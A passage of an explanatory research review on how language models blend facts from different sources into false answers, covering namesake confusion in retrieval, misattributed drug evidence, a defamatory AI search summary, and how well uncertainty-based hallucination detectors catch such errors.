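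This account is compatible with blending, because it predicts how many statements will be false but not which ones. If a model gives the wrong birthday for Anna Berg the chemist, the error counts equally towards h whether the model picked a date at random or used the birthday of Anna Berg the rower.

Rare facts should cause more errors under either explanation, so evidence about frequency can't show which is right. All ten of Naser's models did worse when asked for recent references than for seminal ones, which other texts cite more often. Naser also reports that in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

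The content of a model's errors could show whether it blends sources. Suppose a model gives wrong birthdays for 1,000 people, each of whom has a better-known namesake. If it picks dates at random, about three should match the namesake's birthday. If 100 match, the model is mixing people up. Researchers could test references the same way, by taking those with a real title and wrong authors and checking how often the wrong names are the complete author list of another paper on the same topic.

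### Matching output to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach by building *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool uses an index to find the longest exact match beginning at each word of the output. It then adjusts matches that would break up a word and discards matches contained in longer ones. In a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

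For the sentence about Anna Berg, the tool might find "a chemist born in Oslo in 1931" in one document and "won a national rowing title in 1984" in another. This would show that both phrases were in the training data, but not that the model took them from those documents. The matches are suggestive if the phrases are rare, but common phrases may appear in thousands of documents. Matches from several documents don't indicate an error either, since a true biography could match just as many.

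The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can reproduce a fact in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that renaming the variables in a piece of code interrupts exact matches at each new name. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far less accurately than a competing method. A blended biography has the same problem, since the model may have replaced a name in the middle of a sentence.

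Exact matches may also be concentrated in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgements by the model OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the tokens that matched training text were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in the decision itself, although the decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning. In a blended sentence, the false part is the connection between two facts, and that connection may have no match in the training data.

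To prove where a blend came from, researchers would have to change the training data. If a model credits a chemist with a rowing title won by someone of the same name, they could remove every text about the rower, retrain the model and check whether it still makes the error. Retraining a large model would be extremely expensive, but the test is feasible with small models trained on artificial biographies, where researchers can also choose which people share a name.

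## How do retrieved passages get merged into a false answer, and how often?

When a system answers from retrieved passages, the sources of a blend are easier to find than when a model answers from memory. A developer can save the passages and compare them with the answer. That comparison can reveal at least four different failures. The table illustrates them with Anna Berg the chemist, born in Oslo in 1931, and Anna Berg the rower, who won a national title in 1984. (The other details are invented too.)

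| Failure | What the system had | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Merging people with the same name | One passage about the chemist and one about the rower | The chemist Anna Berg won a rowing title in 1984. |
| Applying one person's evidence to another | A passage about a medal that the chemist's colleague Karin Holm won in 1962 | Anna Berg won a medal in 1962. |
| Splitting the difference between conflicting passages | One passage that gives the chemist's birth year as 1931 and one that gives 1935 | Anna Berg was born in 1933. |
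| Mixing a passage with memory | A passage about the chemist, plus what the model remembers about the rower | The chemist Anna Berg won a rowing title in 1984. |

Two different failures can produce the same false sentence, and only the saved passages show which one occurred. Researchers have much better evidence about confused identities than about compromise values or the mixing of retrieved text with the model's memory.

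### Another man's convictions

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a false summary about him in Google's search results. The summary was an AI Overview, a short text that a language model writes and Google places above the links. According to MacIsaac, it described him as a registered sex offender with several convictions, including one for sexual assault and one for luring a child online. Narcity's *Alleged defamation*, a Canadian Press report from May 2026, also gives his explanation that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

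In its apology, quoted in mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (2026), the First Nation blamed an AI-assisted search that had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you". A Google spokesperson said more generally that the company uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve its systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, which adds that the false summary no longer appears. Google's response is compatible with MacIsaac's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

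MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026, but *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that he has since ended the case. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) dates the notice of discontinuance to 29 July. No court therefore examined which articles the system had used. If MacIsaac is right, a shared surname was enough for the system to attribute another man's criminal record to him, and the people who cancelled the concert had no reason to suspect that two men had been confused.

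### Questions about people and places with the same name

To measure how often models merge retrieved passages into a false answer, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, built a collection of 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different people, places and things that share a name. For each name, they looked for two 100-word passages about different entities that had a run of four to nine words in common. They excluded pairs with a shorter overlap, which suggested different topics, and pairs with a longer one, which suggested nearly identical passages. They then had a language model write a question that the two passages answer differently, and searched for answers about the other entities with that name. The questions have 2.92 answers on average. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found problems in about six.

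One question asks which state Judge Day was born in. The passages describe Charles Bernard Day, born in Alabama, Edward William Day, born in Rhode Island, and William Louis Day, born in Ohio. A program sorts each answer into one of five types by counting the correct facts that appear with a distinguishing part of the right name (c_p) and those that appear without one (c_np). The number of correct facts available, m, is three for Judge Day.

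| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | c_p = m | All three judges, each with his state |
| Partial | c_p is at least 1 but below m, and c_np = 0 | William Louis Day was born in Ohio. |
| Ambiguous | c_p = 0 and c_np = 1 | Judge Day was born in Ohio. |
| No answer | c_p = 0 and c_np = 0 | The passages don't say. |
| Merged | Anything else | Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio. |

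"Anything else" covers answers that give several facts without saying whom they belong to, and answers that name the owner of at least one fact but leave out the owner of another.

This rule only approximates what we would call a fabrication. It can count harmless answers as merged, such as "William Louis Day was born in Ohio, and another judge with that surname was born in Alabama". It can also miss serious errors, because it checks whether the right words appear anywhere in the answer but not how they are connected. If a model named all three judges but swapped their states, the program would label the answer complete. Lee and colleagues noticed this problem but found no swapped answers among the 600 they inspected. On 500 answers, the program's labels agreed with a human's almost as well as two humans agreed with each other.

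The researchers tested five models from 2023. Each received a question and up to five relevant passages, labelled with the full names of their subjects, and an instruction to use only those passages. In a second round, the prompt also contained two worked examples, in which the answer told the entities apart. The table gives percentages of all answers. (The figures without examples follow from the results with examples and the reported changes.)

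| Model | Complete, no examples | Merged, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.8 | 18.9 | 43.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 21.0 | 58.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 22.7 |

Without examples, about a fifth of the answers were merged, whichever model wrote them. GPT-4 gave far more complete answers than GPT-3.5 but merged just as often. (It answered only 500 questions, so its 21% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points.)

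Some of these answers are clear fabrications. One US senator named Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and another served from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. A reader can spot that mistake from the dates alone. But many questions in the collection ask about a profession, and a merged answer such as "Anna Berg was a chemist and a rower" would look ordinary.

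The errors can't come mainly from an inability to find a birthplace in a 100-word passage. With a single relevant passage, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on a measure that rewards giving the right fact with the right name, where 1 is perfect. With all the relevant passages together, they scored between 0.23 and 0.47. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of telling entities apart, because a model that answers correctly about one judge and ignores the other two also loses points in the second test, and because the single-passage test also accepted the shared name.

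Two examples raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by about 20 percentage points and cut its merged answers from 21.0% to 12.8%. The examples concerned different names from those in the test questions, so GPT-4 must already have been able to tell many of the entities apart. Part of the problem was apparently that it hadn't been shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Examples hardly reduced merging in the smaller models, so those models may have had a deeper difficulty.

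These percentages are mainly of historical interest, because nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from 2025 or 2026, and GPT-4's improvement suggests that training could reduce the problem considerably. The rates also apply only when the model receives passages about several entities with the same name. When Lee and colleagues used an ordinary retriever to fetch five passages per question, on average only 1.2 were relevant. The share of merged answers in everyday use therefore depends on how often a retriever returns passages about two namesakes, which will happen much more often for "Anna Berg" than for an unusual name.

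### Evidence about the wrong drug

A model can confuse entities even when they have different names. A doctor might ask how well drug X treats a disease and get an answer that reports a real clinical trial of drug Y as if it had tested drug X. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim call this error *deceptive grounding* in their 2026 paper of the same name. Every claim comes from a real document and the citations are genuine, so an automatic check can rate an answer about the wrong drug as almost perfectly faithful to its sources.

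Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied several conditions. Under the hardest conditions, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. The rate reached 86.7% among models with extra medical training, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. The highest rate in a group of models can't establish that by itself, because the effect of specialisation has to be measured by comparing a specialised model with the general model it was made from.

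Some models make the error far less often than others, with rates ranging from 8% to 87%, but the test conditions were deliberately difficult, so a hospital can't use these rates to predict how often the error will occur in practice. The study's figures from a deployed system are more useful for that. The system made the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because less has been published about them, so more of the retrieved passages concern older drugs for the same disease.

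The researchers also removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Unsurprisingly, the attribution errors disappeared, because a model can't misattribute a trial that isn't in its input. More importantly, the models still failed, and all the remaining failures were *confabulations*, claims with no source in the documents. The available passages seem to determine what kind of error a model makes, while the tendency to answer without suitable evidence is common to both kinds. Removing misleading passages would therefore not be enough to make such a system safe. It would also have to decline to answer when it lacks suitable evidence.

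To catch this error, Caruzzo and colleagues use a separate check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human judgements, 97.0% of the answers it flagged contained the error (precision), and it caught 98.7% of all the errors (recall). At those rates, if 7.8% of 10,000 answers contained the error, the check would catch about 770 of the 780 errors and wrongly flag about 24 good answers. If only 1% of the answers contained the error and the check flagged good answers at the same rate, its precision would fall to about 80% by the same arithmetic.

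These results are excellent, but it isn't clear that the check would work as well for people. Two drugs normally have different names, so the name in the passage is a strong clue that the evidence is about a different drug. The two passages about Anna Berg give the same name, so the check would have to distinguish the two women by their professions and dates.

Mistaken identity can do more damage when a model acts on its answer. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), a benchmark design for models that use software on a person's behalf, includes people with the same name, several versions of one document, and projects that appear under one name in different systems. It rates opening the wrong document as low risk, but deleting, cancelling or closing the wrong item as critical.

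### How a model ties a fact to its owner

A language model represents each token in a passage as a vector, rather than keeping a table with a row for each person. If a passage gives a chemist's year of birth as 1931, the vector for "1931" picks up information from the words before it as the model processes the text. If it picks up enough from words such as "chemist" and "Oslo", the model can later identify 1931 as the chemist's year of birth. Researchers call this connection between an entity and its attributes *binding*.

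The model finds the year through attention. When it is about to write the next token, it gives every earlier token a score for how well that token matches what it needs. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next step of the calculation.

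A toy calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a user asks when the chemist Anna Berg was born, and each passage gives the birth year of a different Anna Berg. We ignore all other tokens and give a year 3 points if its passage is about someone with the right name, plus 2 more if the profession matches. The chemist's year scores 5 and the others score 3.

| Other women called Anna Berg | Weight on the chemist's year |
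|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 45% |

With nine namesakes, more than half the weight falls on the wrong years, even though each wrong year scores lower than the right one. If the user leaves out the word "chemist", all the years score 3, and even a single namesake gets half the weight. These percentages only illustrate why binding can become harder as the number of similar entities grows. They aren't predictions for a real model, which has many attention components in many layers and can learn to separate the scores much more sharply.

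The same formula suggests an explanation for the drug errors. If no passage contains a trial of drug X, the best match may be a passage about a trial of drug Y for the same disease. That passage can receive most of the weight even if its score is low, because weights depend only on how scores compare with one another. A model can learn to put the weight on a neutral token instead and answer that nothing was found, but it may not have learned to do this reliably.

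This account is plausible, but neither of the studies above looked inside a model, so they don't test it. The AmbigDocs questions could test it indirectly, since about half have two answers and about 4% have more than five. If weak binding causes merged answers, the share of merged answers should rise with the number of entities, even when the total length of the passages stays the same.

### Do models split the difference?

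Suppose two passages give different birth years for Anna Berg the chemist, 1931 and 1935. A model could report one year, report both, or write 1933, which neither passage supports. Writing 1933 would be the closest textual equivalent of mode interpolation, since a number can lie halfway between two others.

The available studies suggest that systems often choose one side when passages conflict. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which search for documents and write up their findings, by adding one plausible document with a false conclusion. The agents often adopted that conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved and when the other records still contained the right answer. This is a serious failure, but the false answer comes from a single document.

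*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave the models three passages per question. Some came from Wikipedia, and others were false passages written by a language model in the style of an encyclopedia. Yigit-Sert instructed the models to rely on the most reliable information if passages conflicted. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong when the models were given the passages.

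| Passages | GPT-4o, out of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 28 | 20 |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 31 | 23 |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 34 | 28 |
| Three false | 42 | 27 |

(The counts are calculated from the published rates. For Llama, the rates fit 48 questions and not the 49 reported.)

With a single false passage, each model lost only three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o lost 28 correct answers even when none of the passages was deliberately false. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages, which a program had selected, were sometimes incomplete or contained irrelevant material.

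Yigit-Sert also rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with Wikipedia passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, and at least 60% of them must have scored 0. Many of those answers were probably cautious ones, perhaps saying that the passages didn't settle the matter, which the scoring counted as errors because they didn't state the correct fact. The false passages therefore did more harm than the rise from 28 to 42 suggests, because they also replaced hedged answers with definite false ones.

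Neither study shows how often models write something like 1933. Yigit-Sert marked answers as right or wrong, and few misconceptions have a numerical midpoint. Dates, prices and casualty figures would be more suitable. Researchers could give a model two passages with different numbers and count the answers that fall strictly between them. They would have to exclude questions where an average is legitimate, such as a request for a rough estimate from two surveys.

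### Passages mixed with memory

The evidence on models mixing passages with memory is just as thin. When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may well follow the passage, and simply repeating a false passage isn't blending. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models counterfactual medical evidence and concluded that the models were arguably too faithful to it.

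Lee and colleagues found that between 84% and 95% of the words in the models' answers appeared in the passages, but this doesn't show that the models relied on the passages rather than memory. The passages came from Wikipedia, which is a standard part of training data, so a model could have produced many of the same words without reading them. Lee and colleagues suggest that memory may explain why Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B. They hypothesise that a larger model has memorised more about some of the entities and therefore favours certain passages or answers, but they didn't test this.

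Researchers could edit a retrieved passage to test whether the details in an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. Suppose a model learned in training that a famous chemist was born in Oslo in 1931, and a researcher changes the passage to say Bergen and 1941. The answer "Bergen in 1941" would come from the passage, and "Oslo in 1931" would come from memory. "Bergen in 1931" would be a blend of the two, which a reader could notice only by checking each detail against the passage.

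### Do more documents mean more blending?

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested how five models summarised sets of two to ten documents, either news articles or conversations. The models had to list what the documents contained about one subtopic. On average, up to 45% of a summary's content counted as hallucinated for news and up to 75% for conversations. Going from two documents to ten changed these rates by no more than about five percentage points for most models. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose rate rose by up to ten. We might expect a larger increase if models often combined facts from different documents by mistake, because two documents form only one pair that a model could mix up, while ten form 45 pairs.

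The rates don't measure false statements, so they are weaker evidence against blending than they seem. Another language model compared each point in a summary with a list of the points that the documents made about the subtopic. A point that matched nothing on the list counted as hallucinated, even if it was a true statement from the documents about another subtopic. When Belem and colleagues examined more than 700 points by hand, they found that most errors were failures to follow the instructions, such as irrelevant or repeated information, or statements too general to be useful. Neither blending nor plain invention explains most of the 45% and 75%. The figure for conversations also depends heavily on how the researchers treated partial matches, and they chose the lenient option.

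The documents were also unlikely to cause confused identities, because the news articles covered companies and celebrities that are hard to confuse, such as Tesla and Elon Musk, and the researchers had chosen a dataset without contradictory information. The result still shows that adding more documents isn't enough to cause many more errors of this kind. Similar names or closely related evidence may also be necessary.

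The number of documents did matter when they contained nothing about the requested subtopic. Belem and colleagues told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but all the models were more likely to write a summary anyway as the number of documents grew. GPT-3.5 did so about 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, giving the correct reply for 71% of the news sets. The situation is similar for recently approved drugs, where the right evidence is missing and there is plenty of related material to use in its place.

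Newer systems make other kinds of error. In the summer of 2025, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos gave ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal battle over TikTok in the United States (*Not Wrong, But Untrue*, 2025). They asked questions that a journalist might ask, and one of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one error. The error rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites its sources. With so few answers, if the three tools were equally reliable, a gap this large in NotebookLM's favour would still occur by chance about 7% of the time (arithmetic).

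Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations. The tools described an article as written for a general audience without evidence in the text, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. The second error is also an attribution failure, but it removes the attribution instead of crediting the wrong source. The tools also invented some material, including several quotations. In one answer, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea the cited document didn't mention. That idea could have come from another document or from the model's memory, or it could have had no specific source.

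Hagar and colleagues describe no case in which a tool gave one person's words or actions to another. At the deployed medical system's rate of 7.8% of answers, 40 answers should contain about three such errors, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 4%. The most likely reason for the difference is the material. A senator, a court and a technology company are easy to tell apart, whereas the literature on a disease may contain dozens of similar trials of similar drugs.

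## Does a language model show doubt when it blends sources?

A language model can merge two people into one without showing doubt, and common measures of its confidence would probably miss many such answers. No published study seems to have measured confidence on answers labelled as merged or misattributed, so the evidence comes from studies of false answers in general.

### Token probabilities and stated doubt

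The simplest measure uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them together would penalise long answers, so researchers often take their geometric mean instead. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does this for questions that have several possible readings:

confidence = exp((1/T) · Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability of token t, given everything before it. The false part of a blend may be a single word, which has little effect on this average. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.95. If one of them, the word "rowing", instead has a probability of 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.88. An unusual but harmless choice of words could cause the same drop.

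A model can also express doubt in words. *I Don't Know* (2026) tests this with 30 questions and RAG systems built on a GPT model and a Mistral model. The plain GPT system answered 22 questions confidently with relevant passages and 19 with incomplete ones, so its wording was a poor guide to whether it had enough evidence. The plain Mistral system did better, answering 19 confidently with relevant passages and 8 with incomplete ones. Both models nearly always expressed uncertainty when the passages were irrelevant.

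A passage about the wrong Anna Berg is more like an incomplete passage than an irrelevant one, because it contains the right name. Adding a step in which the GPT system assessed its own uncertainty cut its confident answers to 6 with incomplete passages. It also cut them to 12 with relevant passages, so the system gave far fewer usable answers.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. Suppose a model gives five answers when a user asks for the birth year of Anna Berg the chemist:

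- "1931."
- "She was born in 1931."
- "Anna Berg's year of birth was 1931."
- "1935."
- "She was born in 1928."

A second program compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The first three answers form one group, and the last two form a group each. The groups hold 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the answers. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of these shares:

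H = −Σ p · log₂ p = 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

H would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 2.32 bits, the maximum, if all five differed. A developer can set a threshold for H above which the system declines to answer or searches for more evidence.

The grouping matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Without it, "1931" and "She was born in 1931" would count as disagreement. But the grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the program put the two answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

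Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten answers per question and no retrieved passages. Semantic entropy reached an average ROC AUC of 0.79 at predicting wrong answers, where guessing gives 0.5. Entropy without the grouping reached 0.69. (In these tests, the researchers mostly weighted each group by the probabilities of its answers, but simply counting answers, as in the example, worked about as well.)

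The researchers also adapted the method to biographies, a task closer to the problem of blending. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people with little about them online, and a program extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This average predicted false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

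The method could still miss the blend that gave a chemist a rowing title. It might turn the claim about the title into the question "Which national title did Anna Berg win in 1984?" If the model answers "rowing" every time, the entropy is zero. That answer is correct for one of the two women, so the blend passes, as it can in any check that tests each fact separately.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say plainly that it doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned in training. (The terminology is a trap for anyone comparing studies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is phrased, which is nearly the opposite.)

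A model can repeat the same error every time it answers a question. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical text in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. That share would be higher if it included errors repeated in different words. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) includes these, calling an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers have the same meaning as the model's default answer.

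A model can give ten matching answers without complete certainty. If it gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, it will give that answer ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Asking more often would reveal some of these cases, but would take more computation.

Semantic entropy does worst on questions chosen because people often get them wrong. On TruthfulQA, a collection of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, with wide variation in both groups. Classifiers trained on the model's activations reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92, so activations can indicate an error even when the model's sampled answers agree. This signal may be specific to misconceptions, however, and the classifiers for false references described earlier failed to transfer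 even from author names to titles.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

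Each model and measure had its own threshold, chosen to best separate correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side, but some would do so whenever the scores for correct answers and errors overlap. More worryingly, Mistral-Instruct gave the first token a probability of 0.9 or more in about a fifth of its errors. The equivalent figure for the base model was only 0.5, so training the model to follow instructions seems to have made its confidence less informative.

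The confident errors were also fairly stable across settings. Simhi and colleagues compared the child's message with a setting in which two students prepare for a test. For Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random selections of errors, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. But the models answered from memory, and the study doesn't separate blends from other errors.

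### Do blends from passages repeat?

We might expect a false answer blended from retrieved passages to repeat, because the passages stay the same in every run. If the model copies the same words from them each time, its answers will agree, and semantic entropy will be zero even though the answer is false.

But the model's answers can vary even when the passages are fixed. For example, a question might ask when Anna Berg was born without mentioning her profession, and the model might have one passage about each woman with that name. If both birth years match the question equally well, the model might give each year in half of its answers, and the entropy would be 1 bit. Each year is right for one of the women, so the disagreement would show that the question is ambiguous. If a question is about drug X and the only suitable-looking passage describes a trial of drug Y, the model seems much more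 likely to repeat the same misattribution, because no second trial competes with it. The conjecture could therefore be true for only one of these kinds of blend.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model shows doubt when it blends sources. It sets out five requirements for how a measure of uncertainty should change when a model receives passages. One is that uncertainty should rise when the model answers a question correctly on its own but incorrectly with passages. Semantic entropy, one such measure, fell in these cases.

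Existing uncertainty measures met only two of the five requirements. Uncertainty should fall under two of the requirements, rise under two and stay about the same under one, so a measure that fell whenever the input contained passages would also meet two. The existing measures plausibly behave this way, which would be a bad sign for catching blends. However, Soudani and colleagues identified wrong answers by comparing them with a reference answer, so an error copied from one misleading passage counted the same as one assembled from two.

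*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports that relevant documents significantly raised models' confidence in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, although the models could already answer the questions correctly without them. Irrelevant documents can have the opposite effect. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones lowered both accuracy and certainty on two of three tasks. Blends tend to come from passages that are close to the question, so the first result is probably the better guide to how confident a model is when it blends sources.

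*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) provides evidence against the conjecture. It reports a correlation of 0.85 between token entropy and hallucination rate in 2,000 RAG answers. In the high-entropy range, 72% of answers were hallucinated. In a manual check of 100 of these failures, 67 involved a top-ranked passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory. Misleading passages that are closely related to the question can therefore produce visible doubt.

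Judges rated 94% of the low-entropy answers in that study as grounded in fact. Repeated blends would fall in the remaining 6%, but some could also be among the 94% if the judges checked each fact separately.

Researchers could test the conjecture directly by asking each AmbigDocs question ten times with the same passages. Lee and colleagues' existing program could label the answers as merged or complete, and researchers could then compare the semantic entropy of the two groups. If merged answers varied as little as complete ones, the conjecture would hold for people with the same name.

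### Copying and remembering

Measurements inside a model might succeed where repeated questioning fails, much as trajectory variance was meant to do for image generators. *ReDeEP*, a detector presented at ICLR 2025, relies on a difference between two kinds of component in the model. Some attention heads, which carry information between tokens, mainly copy content from the retrieved passages. Some feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, mainly add facts the model learned in training.

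ReDeEP calculates two scores for the text the model writes. The context score compares the internal vector of a new token with the vectors of the passage tokens that the copying heads attend to most. The memory score measures how much the selected feed-forward layers change the model's prediction of the next token. In simplified form, the detector combines them as

risk = a · memory score − b · context score

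where a and b are weights chosen on labelled examples. The risk is high when the model adds a lot from memory and makes little use of the passages.

This approach should work for blends of a passage with the model's memory, since the remembered part would raise the memory score. It works poorly for the rowing chemist because the model can copy "chemist" from one passage and "rowing" from the other. The context score is then high and the memory score low, so the answer looks safe. Neither score measures whether the copied facts belong to the same person.

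*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) retested ReDeEP and other detectors on parts of RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinations. The table gives the range of AUCs across three models: Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2.

| Detector | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.63–0.72 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Lookback Lens (share of attention on the passages) | 0.71–0.76 | 0.49–0.60 |
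| Output probability | 0.67–0.75 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.62–0.67 | 0.54–0.61 |

ReDeEP did slightly worse than plain output probability on questions and slightly better on summaries, so looking inside the model helped little here. Semantic entropy did even worse on questions, scoring 0.60 for Mistral and 0.53 for the smaller Llama 2, far below its 0.79 on questions without passages.

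*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a second annotation of RAGTruth that found errors in 676 answers originally marked as clean. In one case, the source gave a total of 100 people, and the answer changed this to 100 passengers and 5 crew. The 100 comes from the source but is applied to a different group, so the error is similar to a blend. Scoring against the original labels can reward a detector for missing such errors.

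### Why copying can hide a blend

Kuleshova and colleagues also explain why token entropy works poorly with passages. They studied *induction heads*, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains "Oslo University" and the model has just written "Oslo", an induction head raises the probability of "University". When the researchers disabled these heads on correct answers that relied heavily on them, the answers became less probable and entropy rose.

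The same heads also activate neurons that flatten the probabilities over the next token. A correctly copied answer can therefore look more doubtful than it should. To compensate, Kuleshova and colleagues multiply two quantities:

score = inactivity of the induction heads × token entropy

An answer with an entropy of 1.5 scores 1.2 if inactivity is 0.8 but only 0.3 if inactivity is 0.2. This weighting reduces false alarms on correct copied answers, and the method matched or beat the strongest alternatives in most of the paper's tests.

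For a blend made entirely of copied parts, the correction would work in the wrong direction. Even if the model's token probabilities showed some doubt where it switched from the chemist to the rower, active induction heads would shrink the score. Induction heads could even help cause the switch, because both passages contain the name "Anna Berg", and a head that continues what followed the name earlier could continue from either passage. Kuleshova and colleagues didn't test this, but passages about people with the same name would be a good way to do so.

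### Features, graphs and groundedness scores

*Semantic entropy probes* are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations during a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced them to avoid repeated sampling, and *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses them alongside the distinction between context and memory. Because a probe learns to predict semantic entropy, an accurate probe would give a low value to an error that the model repeats across samples.

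Other detectors use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a small classifier on features that are active when answers depart from their passages. The classifier may miss blends if its labelled training examples contain too few of them, or if joining two identities doesn't activate any distinctive feature. Unlike ReDeEP, it doesn't assume that copied text is safe.

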